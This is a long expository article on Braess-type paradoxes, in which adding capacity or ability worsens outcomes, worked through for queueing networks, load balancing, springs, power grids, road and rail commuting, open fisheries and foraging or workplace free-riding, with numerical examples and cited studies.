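Suppose that 3 jobs enter the network per unit of time. Half of them take each route, so each server receives 1.5 jobs per unit of time and keeps each job for ⅔ of a unit, and the whole trip takes 2⅔ units. An extra link then connects the two servers and takes 1 unit to cross. The new route avoids both slow stages and at first takes only ⅔ + 1 + ⅔ = 2⅓ units, so users switch to it. They stop switching when the link and the second server together take 2 units, as long as the slow stage they replace. Each server then handles 2 jobs per unit of time and keeps each job for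 1 unit. One job per unit of time follows each of the three routes, and every trip takes 3 units.

Kameda (2013), in *Models of Paradoxical Coincident Cost Degradation in Noncooperative Networks*, shows that in general the trip time rises from 2 + 1/(*φ* − *λ*) to 3, where *λ* is half the arrival rate, whenever *φ* − 1 lies between *λ* and 2*λ*. This condition means that a server takes less than 1 unit of time with half the jobs and more than 1 unit with all of them. With these constants, the increase is always below 50 percent. Kameda (2009) showed in *Coincident Cost Improvement vs. Degradation by Adding Connections to Noncooperative Networks* that with other constants the trip time can rise by any amount up to a doubling, and that the rise is closest to a doubling when the servers are almost full.

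Users in this model know only the average delays. Calvert, Solomon and Ziedins (1997), in *Braess's paradox in a queueing network with state-dependent routing*, let customers see how many others were ahead of them before they chose a route, and the extra link could still lengthen the average trip. Ziedins (2007), in *A Paradox in a Queueing Network with State-Dependent Routing and Loss*, studied queues with limited room, where some customers are lost. Faster servers at the second stage can change customers' choices in a way that raises the total expected cost of these losses.

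### Identical computers that share their work

In the networks of Braess and of Cohen and Kelly, each user accounts for a negligible share of the traffic. Hisao Kameda, a computer scientist at the University of Tsukuba, and his co-authors found a loss that depends on users being few and large. Two identical computers each receive *φ* jobs per unit of time and can process *μ*. Engineers connect them so that each computer's manager can forward some of her jobs to the other, which adds a transfer time *t* to each forwarded job. Each manager wants to minimise the average time of the jobs that arrive at her own computer. Forwarding looks pointless, because the other computer is just as busy.

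Suppose each computer can process 10 jobs a second and receives 8. An average job then takes 1/(10 − 8) = 0.5 seconds. Transferring a job takes 1 second, twice as long as finishing it locally. Even so, a manager who forwards 0.4 jobs a second while her neighbour forwards none cuts her average time from 0.5 to 0.48 seconds. The few jobs she forwards take much longer, but the rest move through a shorter queue. Her neighbour's average rises to 0.625 seconds.

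He has the same reason to forward jobs to her. In the Nash equilibrium, both managers forward 2 jobs a second, a quarter of their work. Each computer still processes 8 jobs a second, 6 of its own and 2 from the other, so processing still takes 0.5 seconds. But a quarter of the jobs also spend a second in transit, which raises the average time to 0.75 seconds for both managers. Neither manager would gain by stopping alone. If she kept all her jobs while he went on sending her 2 a second, her computer would receive 10 jobs a second, as many as it can process, and its queue would grow without limit.

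A manager gains by forwarding jobs as long as *t* is below *φ*/(*μ* − *φ*)², the time that one job's departure saves the manager's other jobs combined. Here that limit is 2 seconds. The loss is greatest when *t* is half the limit, because a slower connection carries fewer jobs and a faster one delays them less. In the worst case, by Kameda's formula, the average time is multiplied by 1 + *φ*/(8(*μ* − *φ*)). This factor is 1.5 for computers running at 80 percent of capacity and more than 13 at 99 percent, and it has no upper limit. Losses are therefore enormous only in computers close to overload. Kameda also remarks that nobody seems to have reported a severe loss of this kind from a real system.

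A single manager in charge of both computers would forward nothing, since a transfer only wastes time. If every job had its own owner, nobody would forward anything either, because a job would take 0.5 seconds at home and 1.5 seconds away. Kameda, Altman and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Braess-like paradoxes in distributed computer systems* that everyone loses only when the number of users is finite. Kameda and Pourtallier (2002) showed in *Paradoxes in distributed decisions on optimal load balancing* that the loss shrinks and then disappears as the decisions become more widely dispersed. In the example, splitting each computer's jobs between two managers is enough to stop the forwarding. Each manager then handles 4 jobs a second, and forwarding one job saves the manager's other jobs only 1 second in total, which is as long as the transfer takes.

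Kameda proved in 2009 that no static rule for forwarding jobs among identical computers can shorten the average time for every manager, even if the managers cooperate. A static rule ignores the current state of the queues, so it cannot take advantage of one computer being idle while another has a long queue, which is the best reason for connecting them.

### A weight that rises when the string is cut

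Queues involve users who make choices, but *Paradoxical behaviour of mechanical and electrical networks* (Cohen and Horowitz, 1991) describes a case without any. A spring hangs from a support, and a string ⅜ of a metre long connects it to an identical spring below, which holds a weight of ½ newton. Two safety strings, each 1 metre long, run alongside. One joins the support to the top of the lower spring, and the other joins the bottom of the upper spring to the weight. Each spring has no length when unloaded and stretches 1 metre per newton.

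While the linking string holds, the springs are in series, one below the other. Each carries the full weight and stretches ½ metre, so the weight hangs ½ + ⅜ + ½ = 1⅜ metres below the support. The safety strings are slack because each is 1 metre long and spans a gap of only ⅞ of a metre. If someone cuts the linking string, the safety strings tighten and the springs work in parallel, side by side. Each spring then carries half the weight and stretches only ¼ metre, so the weight hangs 1 + ¼ = 1¼ metres below the support, 12.5 centimetres higher than before. Cohen and Horowitz, and the people they asked, would have guessed that it would drop.

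Cutting the linking string raises the weight if the string is between ¼ and ¾ of a metre long. If the string is shorter than ¼ metre, the weight hangs higher with the springs in series than in parallel, so cutting the string lowers it. If the string is longer than ½ metre, the safety strings already carry part of the load. At exactly ½ metre, the weight hangs 1½ metres down, and cutting the string lifts it by 25 centimetres, the largest rise possible with this weight and these springs.

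The arrangement is Braess's network in another material, and an electrical circuit can reproduce it as well.

| Road network | Springs and strings | Electrical circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Force | Current |
| Travel time | Length | Voltage |
| Narrow road | Spring | Resistor |
| Wide road with a fixed travel time | String | Zener diode, which holds a fixed voltage |

Cohen and Horowitz call the translation between traffic, springs and circuits exact. At every junction, as much traffic, force or current leaves as arrives, and all the paths in use between two points have the same travel time, length or voltage. With a weight of 1 newton and a linking string of no length, the weight hangs at 2 metres before the string is cut and 1½ metres after, the same numbers as in the textbook version of Braess's network. In the circuit, half an ampere produces 1¼ volts, and adding another path raises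 this to 1⅜ volts. Nagurney and Nagurney built a circuit of this kind from standard components in 2016 and measured the paradox in it. They also list experiments with springs, and studies of gas pipelines and tiny fluid channels that found similar effects.

The springs settle where the total potential energy of the springs and the weight is lowest. A string only restricts movement, so cutting one can never raise this minimum. Here the energy falls by ⅛ of a joule, because the springs release 3/16 and lifting the weight takes up 1/16. The weight's height, however, can either rise or fall when a string is cut. Drivers similarly settle where the sum of areas is smallest, although they care about travel time.

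The paradox therefore doesn't require anyone to make choices. It can occur wherever a system settles at the minimum of one quantity and people judge it by another, unless the two always move together. They do in a network made only of such springs, with no strings, where the total energy is always minus half the weight times its distance from the support. Cutting a spring lowers the energy, so the weight must hang lower too. Cohen and Horowitz note that the paradox also cannot occur in networks of ordinary resistors, just as it cannot in road networks whose travel times are all proportional to traffic.

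The springs have no payoffs, and a weight is no worse off for hanging low, so this is a reversal only by analogy. In a power grid, the measure people care about is less arbitrary, because an overloaded line can cause a blackout.

### When a stronger line overloads another

Electricity spreads over all the lines of a grid according to physical laws, and nobody picks its route. A simple example is a ring in which two generators alternate with two consumers. Each generator produces 100 megawatts, each consumer uses 100, and every line carries 50. In the linear approximation that engineers often use, making one line three times as strong raises its flow to 60. The consumer at its end then needs only 40 from the other generator, which must send its remaining 60 to the other consumer. The unchanged line opposite the stronger one therefore also carries 60. If that line is safe only up to 55, the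 upgrade overloads it.

In this approximation, the flows minimize the sum of their squares, each divided by the strength of its line. The upgrade lowers that sum from 10,000 to 8,000, but the operator worries about the busiest unimproved line, where the flow has risen by a fifth. *Nonlocal failures in complex supply networks by single link additions* (Witthaut and Timme, 2013) describes a similar result in a simulated eight-node grid, where a new line never increases total losses but can raise the maximum load on a single line.

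In *Understanding Braess' Paradox in power grids*, Schäfer, Pesch and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a laboratory grid of four machines. They upgraded one line by cutting its reactance, which limits the flow of alternating current, from 0.25 to 0.01 ohms. As they had calculated, the current fell on a neighbouring line but rose on the most heavily loaded line, which was farther away. They did not push the grid to failure, because that would have destroyed the equipment.

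The extra flow runs around the ring, adding to the load on lines where it matches the existing direction and reducing it on the others. Larger grids have many rings, so Schäfer and colleagues proposed checking only the shortest loop that contains both the upgraded line and the busiest one. If the extra flow around that loop runs the same way as the existing flow on the busiest line, they predict that the upgrade will be harmful. In simulations on four types of network, this rule identified between 72 and 89 percent of the harmful upgrades. It was wrong in 3 to 11 percent of cases, and it could not be applied when equally short loops gave conflicting predictions. They counted an upgrade as harmful if it caused any more than a negligible increase in the load on the busiest line, which helps to explain why they think the paradox may be the norm.

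They also simulated planned extensions of the German grid for the hour with the most wind power in a 2020 scenario. New lines near Gütersloh, in the area of the operator Amprion, increased the flow along a whole corridor to the Ruhr. Many of the corridor lines not due for strengthening belonged to another operator, Tennet. A planned direct-current link from Emden, on the North Sea coast, to the Ruhr drew so much power towards Emden that it overloaded an older line into the town. This is arguably an ordinary bottleneck at the entrance to the new link. The plan also included strengthening the older line, and doing that first would avoid the overload. The Gütersloh case is closer to Braess's paradox, and harder to prevent because two companies would have to plan together.

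### Grids that fall out of step

Adding a line can also stop a grid from working at all. The machines in an alternating-current grid must turn at the same speed. Power flows from a machine that is slightly ahead in its rotation to one that is behind, and the flow is greatest when the lead is a quarter turn. *Cycle flows and multistabilty in oscillatory networks* (2016) uses the same ring of four to explain how an added line can cause this failure.

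Suppose that each line can carry at most 1 unit and each generator produces 2. All four lines are full, and across each of them the generator is a quarter turn ahead of the consumer. Around the ring, the phase alternately falls and rises by a quarter turn, returning to its starting value. If engineers strengthen one line, it can carry its 1 unit with a smaller lead. The flows cannot change because the other lines are full, but the phase differences around the ring no longer cancel, so no steady state is possible and the machines fall out of step. With one line of unlimited strength, the ring can support only about 1.76 units per generator instead of 2.

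Dirk Witthaut and Marc Timme first described this loss of synchrony in 2012. *Optimal network design for synchronization of coupled oscillators* (2015) gives the numbers for their example. Four generators and four consumers, each producing or using 0.95 units, share ten lines with a capacity of 1, so the grid runs close to its limit before the change. Nagurney and Nagurney report that in these models extra lines made the grid more stable on average, and only particular ones weakened it or made it unstable. Coletta and Jacquod (2015), in *Linear Stability and the Braess Paradox in Coupled Oscillators Networks*, found overloads and reduced stability, sometimes separately and sometimes together, in a model with the layout of the British grid.

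*Predicting the occurrence of Braess paradox in the synchronization threshold* (Arches, Fleurantin and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to recognise harmful lines in advance. The lines of a network must have a certain minimum strength for its machines to stay in step, and a harmful new line raises that threshold. Just below the threshold, the machines start to drift apart in a definite pattern. A new line between two machines pulls the one that is ahead back and the one that is behind forward. If the drift moves the two machines in those same directions relative to each other, the line adds to the drift and raises the threshold. The rule is exact only for a very weak new line. On random networks it also classified most full-strength lines correctly, though it missed some harmful ones and flagged some harmless ones.

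Grid operators can respond to a harmful line without removing it. Tchawou Tchuisseu, Gomila and colleagues (2018), in *Curing Braess' Paradox by Secondary Control in Power Grids*, found in a small simulated grid that strong enough secondary control, which automatically returns a grid to its normal frequency, may remove the paradox. Operators can also switch lines off. According to *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), most transmission networks normally run with every line in service, and disconnecting well-chosen lines can improve their performance.

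## Wider roads beside a railway and better boats in an open fishery

Every traveller in Braess's network has to drive. In many cities commuters can also take a train, and a better road can then fail to shorten journeys for a simpler reason that involves no shortcut between routes. People switch from the train to the improved road until driving is no faster than the train. Fishers similarly enter a fishing ground until it pays no better than other work.

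### A road that fills up again

Suppose 1,000 people travel to a city centre every morning, *x* of them by car and the rest by train. The drive takes 10 + 0.07*x* minutes, and the train takes 45 minutes however many people ride it. People switch to whichever is faster, so 500 of them drive and everyone's trip takes 45 minutes. This is Pigou's example with a railway in place of the wide road, except that people now use both options.

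The city then widens the road, which cuts the drive to 10 + 0.055*x* minutes. The 500 drivers would need only 37.5 minutes if nobody joined them, but train riders switch until about 636 people drive and everyone needs 45 minutes again. Transport economists call this the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, partly after Anthony Downs, an American economist who wrote about rush-hour traffic on expressways in 1962. The new lanes neither shorten nor lengthen anyone's trip, so this is not a reversal.

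It becomes one if the train trip takes longer when fewer people ride. A railway that loses passengers usually runs fewer trains, so the remaining passengers wait longer. Suppose the trip by train takes 30 + 0.03*x* minutes, where *x* is the number of people who drive. With the old road, 500 people drive and everyone needs 45 minutes, as before. With the wider road, 800 people drive and everyone needs 54 minutes.

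This is the Downs–Thomson paradox, which Nagurney and Nagurney trace to Downs and to a 1977 book by J. M. Thomson. The wider road's direct effect is to save each of the 500 original drivers 7.5 minutes. Its strategic effect is to draw 300 more people onto the road, which adds 16.5 minutes to the drive and 9 to the train trip. All 1,000 travellers are worse off, including the 200 who never used the road.

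The harm depends on how much the city widens the road, much as the neighbours' loss at the well depended on how good the pump was.

| Added road capacity | Drivers, train always 45 minutes | Everyone's trip | Drivers, train slows as riders leave | Everyone's trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 45 | 500 | 45 |
| 27% | 636 | 45 | 800 | 54 |
| 40% | 700 | 45 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 45 | 1,000 | 45 |
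| 180% | 1,000 | 35 | 1,000 | 35 |

The city has to double the road just to get the trip back to 45 minutes, and by then the railway has no passengers. The trip drops below 45 minutes only if the city widens the road further.

With these numbers, a planner would put everybody on the train, where the trip would take 30 minutes. This arrangement can't last if people choose for themselves, since the first person to drive would have an empty road and arrive in 10 minutes. He would save 20 minutes but add a total of about 30 minutes to the other 999 people's trips.

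### What can prevent the loss

One remedy is for the city to pay the railway to keep its old timetable after the widening. The train then still takes 45 minutes, 636 people drive, and nobody loses time. Nobody saves time either, because the subsidy turns the Downs–Thomson case into the Pigou–Knight–Downs case, and the city pays for both the road and the empty seats. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2017) studied such subsidies in *Overcoming the Downs-Thomson Paradox by transit subsidy policies*, using a model where the railway chooses its fleet and fares and travellers choose when to leave home.

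Spending the money on the train works better. With the road unchanged, making the train five minutes faster at every level of ridership attracts 125 drivers, and everyone's trip, by car or train, falls from 45 minutes to 36.25. The saving is larger than five minutes because the new riders speed up the train further.

Fares matter as well as timetables. In *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (2025), commuters choose between ordinary cars and shared self-driving ones. Widening the bottleneck always lowers the cost of commuting if the fare covers only the cost of one more ride, or if a monopolist sets it freely. If the fare equals the average cost per ride, widening can raise the cost of commuting. This is most likely when many people use the shared cars, because each rider who leaves then causes others to leave.

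The standard analysis makes the strong assumptions that the number of trips is fixed, that travellers care only about which option is faster or cheaper, and that trains never get crowded. Zhang and colleagues relaxed all three in *The Downs–Thomson paradox with imperfect mode substitutes and alternative transit administration regimes* (2016). The second assumption matters a good deal in the example. If 400 of the 1,000 people cannot drive, only 600 can use the wider road. They need 43 minutes, two fewer than before, while the 400 on the train need 48, three more. Total travel time is unchanged, so the time the drivers save equals the time the train passengers lose.

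Widening the road also makes it easier for the railway to lose all its riders. Suppose the train trip takes 39 minutes plus the wait, and the railway runs one train an hour for every 100 riders. With 500 riders, five trains run each hour, the average wait is 6 minutes, and the trip takes 45. After the widening, ridership settles at about 273, the average wait is 11 minutes, and everyone's trip takes 50. But if ridership ever drops below 200, each rider who leaves makes trains less frequent and drives away more riders, until all 1,000 travelers are on the road and their trips take 65 minutes. With the old road, this would happen only if ridership dropped below 86. In *The Downs-Thomson paradox*, Afimeimounga, Solomon and Ziedins used a queueing model to study such cases, which can have several equilibria, not all of them stable.

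A wider road can therefore do this kind of damage only in a city where the railway has many passengers to lose. Downs thought that road and rail times become equal only where the great majority of rush-hour commuters use trains with their own tracks. His example was central London, where about 85 percent of morning commuters came by public transport in 2001 and 11 percent by car.

### Laboratory tests

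Denant-Boèmont and Hammiche tested the Downs–Thomson paradox in *Downs-Thomson paradox and public transit capacity choice in the laboratory* (2012). The experimenters set the road capacity, an operator then chose the public transport capacity, and the other participants chose whether to travel by road or public transport. In theory, the operator should offer as little capacity as possible, so a bigger road should lower every traveller's payoff and a smaller one should raise the total payoff.

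The first prediction held, as a bigger road drew participants out of public transport and lowered the payoff of the whole group. The second failed, as removing the extra capacity afterwards did not raise payoffs. This suggests that a city may not recover simply by narrowing its roads. Operators also offered more capacity than the theory predicts, although *Public Transit Capacity and Users' Choice*, an earlier version of the study, reports that travellers came remarkably close to the equilibrium once the operator had chosen.

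In another experiment, published in 2014, groups of 10 or 16 people chose between a road and a metro that cost each rider less when more people used it. In two of the sessions with 16 players, participants knew only the lowest and highest possible cost of the road. An average of 6.3 players took the road when it was unimproved and 10.6 when it was improved, and the group's total travel cost rose from 176.5 to 201.9, or by 14 percent. Theory predicts a bigger increase, because more players than predicted took the unimproved road and fewer took the improved one. Players who knew all the costs behaved much the same.

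The Pigou–Knight–Downs case was the other type of network in Morgan, Orzen and Sefton's experiment, where players' adjustments only undermined the gain.

### Traffic that new roads create

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns the amount of driving. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), Duranton and Turner compared 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They found that metropolitan areas with 10 percent more lane-kilometres of interstate highway had about 10 percent more driving on those highways.

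Cities may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, so Duranton and Turner also predicted each city's highways from things that modern traffic could not have influenced, such as the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850 and the railways of 1898. They got the same result. The extra traffic came from residents who drove more, from trucks and other commercial vehicles, and from people who moved to the city. Little of it came from other roads. More public transport had no measurable effect on driving.

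A one-for-one response fits the Pigou–Knight–Downs case, in which traffic grows until the road is as slow as before. It is not evidence of a Downs–Thomson loss, which would require trips to get slower. It also doesn't mean the roads were worthless, because people presumably had reasons to make the extra trips.

Alex Anas objected in *"Downs's Law" under the lens of theory* (2024) that Duranton and Turner measured congestion as distance driven per kilometre of road rather than as delay. He proved in a series of models that more road capacity always reduces delay, even after the city's population has had time to grow. Part of his argument is that demand for travel responds only weakly to travel time. If people drive more because driving has become quicker, the extra traffic cannot cancel all the time saved, because they would then have no reason to drive more.

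That reasoning fails when people have an alternative of fixed quality, as the train riders in the first example do. They keep switching as long as the road is even slightly faster. Amedi (2026), in *Who Drives the Fundamental Law of Road Congestion?*, suggests that for many households the alternative is doing without a car, or without a second one. In his model, some households are always undecided about buying. A wider road leads them to buy, and the new cars fill the road until buying is no longer worthwhile for the next household. Congestion then returns to its old level. Extra capacity brings lasting relief only where everybody who might want a car already has one.

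Amedi tested this with records of individual households in Israel. New road capacity had no effect on driving in rural areas but a large effect in cities, and in the densest parts traffic may grow by a larger percentage than the roads. Existing car owners drove only a little more, and most of the increase came from young families on low to middle incomes who bought a second car. Amedi expects a weaker response in American cities today than Duranton and Turner found, since car ownership there is now almost universal.

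According to these results, the risk is greatest in dense cities with few cars and good public transport, which is also where the Downs–Thomson mechanism would work. The results do not measure the loss itself.

Estimates from other countries differ. Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner (2024), in *Highway traffic in Britain*, found that between 2001 and 2020 traffic grew by a larger percentage than highway capacity, while population and employment grew by a smaller percentage. They conclude that driving did not become more costly. But they base this on a model like Anas's rather than on measured speeds, and more traffic per lane would ordinarily slow a busy road.

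Two other studies looked at speed or time directly. According to Garcia-López and colleagues, Ossokina, Van Ommeren and Van Mourik found that widening Dutch highways saved travel time worth 40 percent of the investment, despite much heavier traffic. Kim found that roadworks in California raised speeds for about a year before heavier traffic cancelled the gain. Neither study found a net loss of time like the nine minutes in the example, so the Downs–Thomson paradox has firmer support from theory and the laboratory than from real cities.

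### Better boats in an open fishery

In an open fishery, anyone with a boat may fish. The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon and the American biologist Milner Schaefer developed the standard model in the 1950s. In this model, an unfished stock of *X* tonnes grows by *rX*(1 − *X*/*K*) tonnes a year, where *K* is the largest stock the sea can support and *r* is the growth rate when fish are few. Growth is slow when the stock is tiny, because few fish are breeding, and slow near *K*, because food is short. It is fastest at *K*/2.

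Each boat catches a fixed share *q* of the stock *X* every year. If fish sell for *p* a tonne, the boat earns *pqX*. It costs *c* to run, including what the crew could earn elsewhere. Boats join the fishery when *pqX* is greater than *c* and leave when it is smaller. The fleet stops changing when *pqX* = *c*, so the stock settles at *X* = *c*/(*pq*). The stock stays there only if the fleet catches exactly what the fish add each year, so the lasting catch is *rX*(1 − *X*/*K*).

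Suppose *r* is 0.4, *K* is 1,000, *p* is 1, *c* is 4, and each boat catches 1 percent of the stock a year, so *q* is 0.01. The stock settles at 400 tonnes, and 24 boats share a catch of 96 tonnes a year. Then better nets and engines double *q* to 0.02. At first each boat catches 8 tonnes a year instead of 4 and makes a profit of 4. But the fleet now takes 192 tonnes a year from a stock that grows by only 96. The stock shrinks, and the profits attract more boats, which shrink it faster. The decline ends at 200 tonnes, where each boat again catches only 4 tonnes a year and makes no profit. The fleet's catch settles at 64 tonnes a year, a third less than before.

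Keeping the old gear would not help any skipper, because with 200 tonnes left in the sea, an old boat would catch 2 tonnes and lose money.

| Share of the stock one boat catches | Stock | Lasting catch | Boats | Catch with a single owner | Owner's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 64 | 16 | 36 | 4 |
| 1% | 400 | 96 | 24 | 84 | 36 |
| 2% | 200 | 64 | 16 | 96 | 64 |

An earlier improvement, from 0.5 to 1 percent, would have raised the catch from 64 tonnes to 96. Better gear is sure to lower the lasting catch only if the stock is already at or below *K*/2, here 500 tonnes. If the stock starts above 500 tonnes, the catch falls only when the improvement pushes the stock further below that level than it started above it.

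A single owner would limit the number of boats to maximize profit, and the new gear would then raise both the catch and the profit (last two columns). With open access, profit is zero with or without the new gear, so the gear only increases the forgone profit, from 36 to 64 a year.

Zero profit also makes it hard to say who loses. The fishers earn what they could earn in other work, with either the old gear or the new. The country gets 32 tonnes less fish, worth 32, but saves 32 by needing eight fewer boats. At a fixed price the two cancel, so the new gear reduces the catch and leaves less life in the sea without lowering the fishers' income. If the price rises when fish become scarce, buyers lose as well, and the higher price attracts still more fishing.

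The fishers themselves can lose during the adjustment if they cannot easily leave the fishery. Fissel and Gilbert (2010) modelled sudden innovations that spread quickly through an open fishery where fishers expect current profits to last. After each innovation fishers buy more boats, and because leaving is costly, the boats stay after the profits have gone. The fishery then goes through booms and busts around a smaller fish stock.

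### Technical progress in real fisheries

In *Technological Change and the Tragedy of the Commons*, Hannesson, Salvanes and Squires (2010) examined 130 years of data from Norway's Lofoten fishery. Catch per worker rose, but more slowly than total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined. They infer from the gap that a shrinking stock cancelled part of the technical progress, most probably because access was open. The Lofoten fishers therefore kept some of the benefit of better gear, a milder outcome than in the example.

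Squires and Vestergaard (2013), in *Technical Change and The Commons*, added technical progress to the standard rule for managing a fish stock and applied the result to data. They found that regulators who ignore progress get misleading advice and give up sizeable profits. Their *Rethinking the commons problem* (2018) also considers how fishers learn from one another. Skippers can copy a neighbour's better method for free, so new methods spread fast and the stock declines at an accelerating rate. The stock may then have no resting point, because a *q* that keeps rising pushes *c*/(*pq*) towards zero.

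Riekhof and Noack (2024), in *Nature's decline and recovery*, reach a less bleak conclusion because they assume that the rest of the economy improves too. Higher industrial wages raise *c*, the income a fisher gives up by staying at sea. If *c* and *q* both double in the example, the stock stays at 400 tonnes and the catch at 96, but 12 boats bring it in instead of 24. Overfishing gets worse only if productivity or prices grow faster in fishing than elsewhere.

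Riekhof and Noack's data on 6,360 fish stocks show that the share of fish caught rises with a country's income per head up to a point, then falls. Richer countries also have fewer fishers. Having fewer fishers doesn't restore the stocks on its own, because each one catches more, but it makes supervision cheaper. Regulation can cost as much as a quarter of the value of the catch, so a government may reasonably wait until progress has shrunk the fleet before it sets limits. In their model, waiting is most dangerous for slow-growing fish and in places where fishers have no other good work.

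## More productive foragers and workers who free ride more

In the open fishery, better gear reduced the catch because the boats shared a limited stock. A group can also lose when nothing is running out, if its members share what they produce and can choose how hard to work. *Abundant resources can trigger reduced consumption* (Vacus and Korman, 2024) analyses two games of this kind, one about animals looking for food and one about workers in a company. It shows that more food or more ability can lead everyone to rely so heavily on the others that each ends up with less than before, which the paper calls a Reverse-Correlation phenomenon.

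### Producers and scroungers

Biologists call an animal that searches for food a producer, and one that looks for chances to eat what others have found a scrounger. Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017) write in *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds* that scrounging is thought to be almost universal among social animals.

In the foraging game, every producer finds 1 + *γ* units of food and every scrounger, who searches less carefully, finds *γ*. The number *γ* measures how abundant food is. Scroungers keep whatever they find. A producer eats a fraction *s* of its find before anyone else arrives, which biologists call the finder's share, and then splits the rest equally with all the scroungers. The other producers are busy searching and get none of it. In a group of *n* animals, *k* of them producers, the payoffs are:

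- producer: *s*(1 + *γ*) + (1 − *s*)(1 + *γ*)/(*n* − *k* + 1)
- scrounger: *γ* + *k*(1 − *s*)(1 + *γ*)/(*n* − *k* + 1)

The animals eat everything they find, so sharing only changes which animals eat the food. Each producer adds one unit to the group's total, so a planner would make every animal a producer, however much food there was.

Suppose there are two animals and the finder's share is one half. The table gives one animal's payoff when *γ* is 2.8 and after it rises to 3.2.

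| Own choice | Other's choice | Own payoff, *γ* = 2.8 | Own payoff, *γ* = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce | Produce | 3.80 | 4.20 |
| Produce | Scrounge | 2.85 | 3.15 |
| Scrounge | Produce | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Scrounge | Scrounge | 2.80 | 3.20 |

The extra food raises every number in the table. At first, producing is slightly better whatever the other animal does, so both produce and each eats 3.8 units. With the extra food, scrounging is slightly better whatever the other does, so both scrounge and each eats 3.2. The extra food alone would give each animal 0.4 more units, and its own switch to scrounging adds 0.05, but the other's switch takes away 1.05.

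An animal that stops producing finds one unit less. But it gets half of what the other animal shares if that animal is a producer, or stops giving away half of what it used to share itself if the other is a scrounger. Either way it gains (1 − *s*)(1 + *γ*)/2. The loss is always one unit, while the gain grows with the amount of food, so producing dominates when *γ* is below (1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*) and scrounging dominates above that.

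At the threshold, both animals switch and each one's payoff drops from 1 + *γ* to *γ*. With *s* = 0.5 the threshold is *γ* = 3, so the payoff drops from 4 to 3 and returns to 4 only when *γ* reaches 4. The drop is always one unit, or a fraction (1 − *s*)/2 of what each animal was eating. That fraction is almost half if the finder gets hardly any head start, and 5 percent if the finder eats nine tenths of the food before the other arrives.

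### Larger groups

With three animals, the change is gradual. Vacus and Korman look for the evolutionarily stable strategy, a kind of Nash equilibrium in which, if the whole group follows the strategy, a few animals that behave differently cannot do better and spread. Here the strategy is a probability of producing, the same for every animal. They prove that if the finder's share is below one half, there is always a range of *γ* over which each animal eats less as food becomes more abundant.

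With a finder's share of 0.2, all three animals produce until *γ* reaches 0.25, when each eats 1.25 units. At *γ* = 0.5, each produces half the time and eats 1 unit. At *γ* = 0.875, none of them produce and each eats 0.875 units. Each eats 1.25 units again only when *γ* reaches 1.25, five times its value when the decline began.

Within this range, the equilibrium payoff is *γ* − 2 + 3/((1 − *s*)(1 + *γ*)). The payoff declines even for finder's shares between one half and two thirds, but the decline is shallower there, and the payoff recovers before the last animal stops producing.

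The proof compares the payoff when every animal produces with the payoff when none does, which settles the question only for three animals. For four, Vacus and Korman turned to simulation. In one case they illustrate, with a finder's share of 0.4, each of the four eats 1.11 units at *γ* = 0.11 but only about 1.06 at *γ* = 0.43, a loss of about 4 percent. With the same finder's share, the greatest loss is about 12 percent for three animals and 30 percent for two, so the two-animal game exaggerates the danger.

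### Workers who share the credit

The company game replaces food with pay. Each of two workers either works hard or coasts. With probability *p* a worker completes a product, whose quality equals the worker's ability *γ* if they worked hard and a fraction *a* of *γ* if they coasted. A worker's salary is a weighted average of the two products' qualities, with weight *s* on their own and 1 − *s* on their colleague's. The payoff is the satisfaction that the salary gives, minus an amount *c* if they worked hard.

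In this game, the satisfaction from a salary of *x* is 1 − e^(−2*x*), so each equal rise in pay adds less than the one before and satisfaction never exceeds 1. Vacus and Korman proved that when *p* and *a* are both one half, for every weight *s* below 1 there is some cost of effort and some range of ability for which the equilibrium payoff falls as both workers become more able.

Suppose that pay depends equally on both products, and measure satisfaction on a scale with a maximum of 100, on which hard work costs 5. The outcomes are then:

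| Ability *γ* | Chance that each works hard | Payoff | Expected quality produced per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 100% | 65.7 | 1.25 |
| 2.75 | 100% | 66.7 | 1.38 |
| 3.00 | 40% | 64.7 | 1.05 |
| 3.25 | 0% | 64.2 | 0.81 |
| 4.00 | 0% | 67.8 | 1.00 |
| 5.50 | 0% | 71.7 | 1.38 |

At an ability of 2.75, working hard beside a hard-working colleague adds just over 5 points of satisfaction, barely enough to make up for the effort. At 3 it adds only 4.5, not enough to be worthwhile, because even a worker who coasts is now well paid. It would still add 5.3 beside a colleague who coasts, so each worker wants to do the opposite of what the other does, which game theorists call a game of chicken. At 3.25 hard work is not worthwhile whatever the colleague does, so both workers coast.

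Between 2.75 and 3.25, ability rises by 18 percent, the workers' payoff falls by about 4 percent and output falls by 41 percent. The employer loses far more than the workers, who at least save the effort. The workers' payoff recovers when ability reaches about 3.7, but output recovers only at 5.5, because people who coast need twice the ability to produce as much. (Below an ability of about 0.26 nobody works hard either, since there is too little to gain.)

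The payoff at an ability of 3 assumes that the two workers behave alike. There are also Nash equilibria in which one worker always works hard and gets 62.9 while the other always coasts and gets 67.9. Their total is still lower than at an ability of 2.75, but the worker who coasts is better off. Both workers are sure to be worse off only once ability is high enough for both to coast.

Vacus and Korman also simulated four workers with a cruder limit, where satisfaction equals the salary up to 1 and then stops rising. A worker's own product had a weight of 0.7. For several costs of effort, both the payoff and total production fell as ability rose over a certain range.

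The effect disappears from the two-worker game if satisfaction equals the salary. Hard work then adds *sp*(1 − *a*)*γ* to a worker's pay whatever the colleague does, and this amount grows with ability. Once it exceeds the cost of effort, both work hard, and they continue to do so at every higher ability. In Vacus and Korman's example, with *s* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.25, this happens at an ability of about 1.43, where the payoff jumps from 0.36 to 0.46.

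The foraging game needs no such limit, because its payoffs are just amounts of food. But in that game, a producer's extra find stays at one unit while the amount at stake in sharing grows. If abundance instead multiplied both kinds of find, so that a scrounger always found, say, three quarters as much as a producer, all the payoffs would rise in proportion. Animals would then have no new reason to switch strategies, so they would always eat more when food was more abundant.

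### When the effect is impossible

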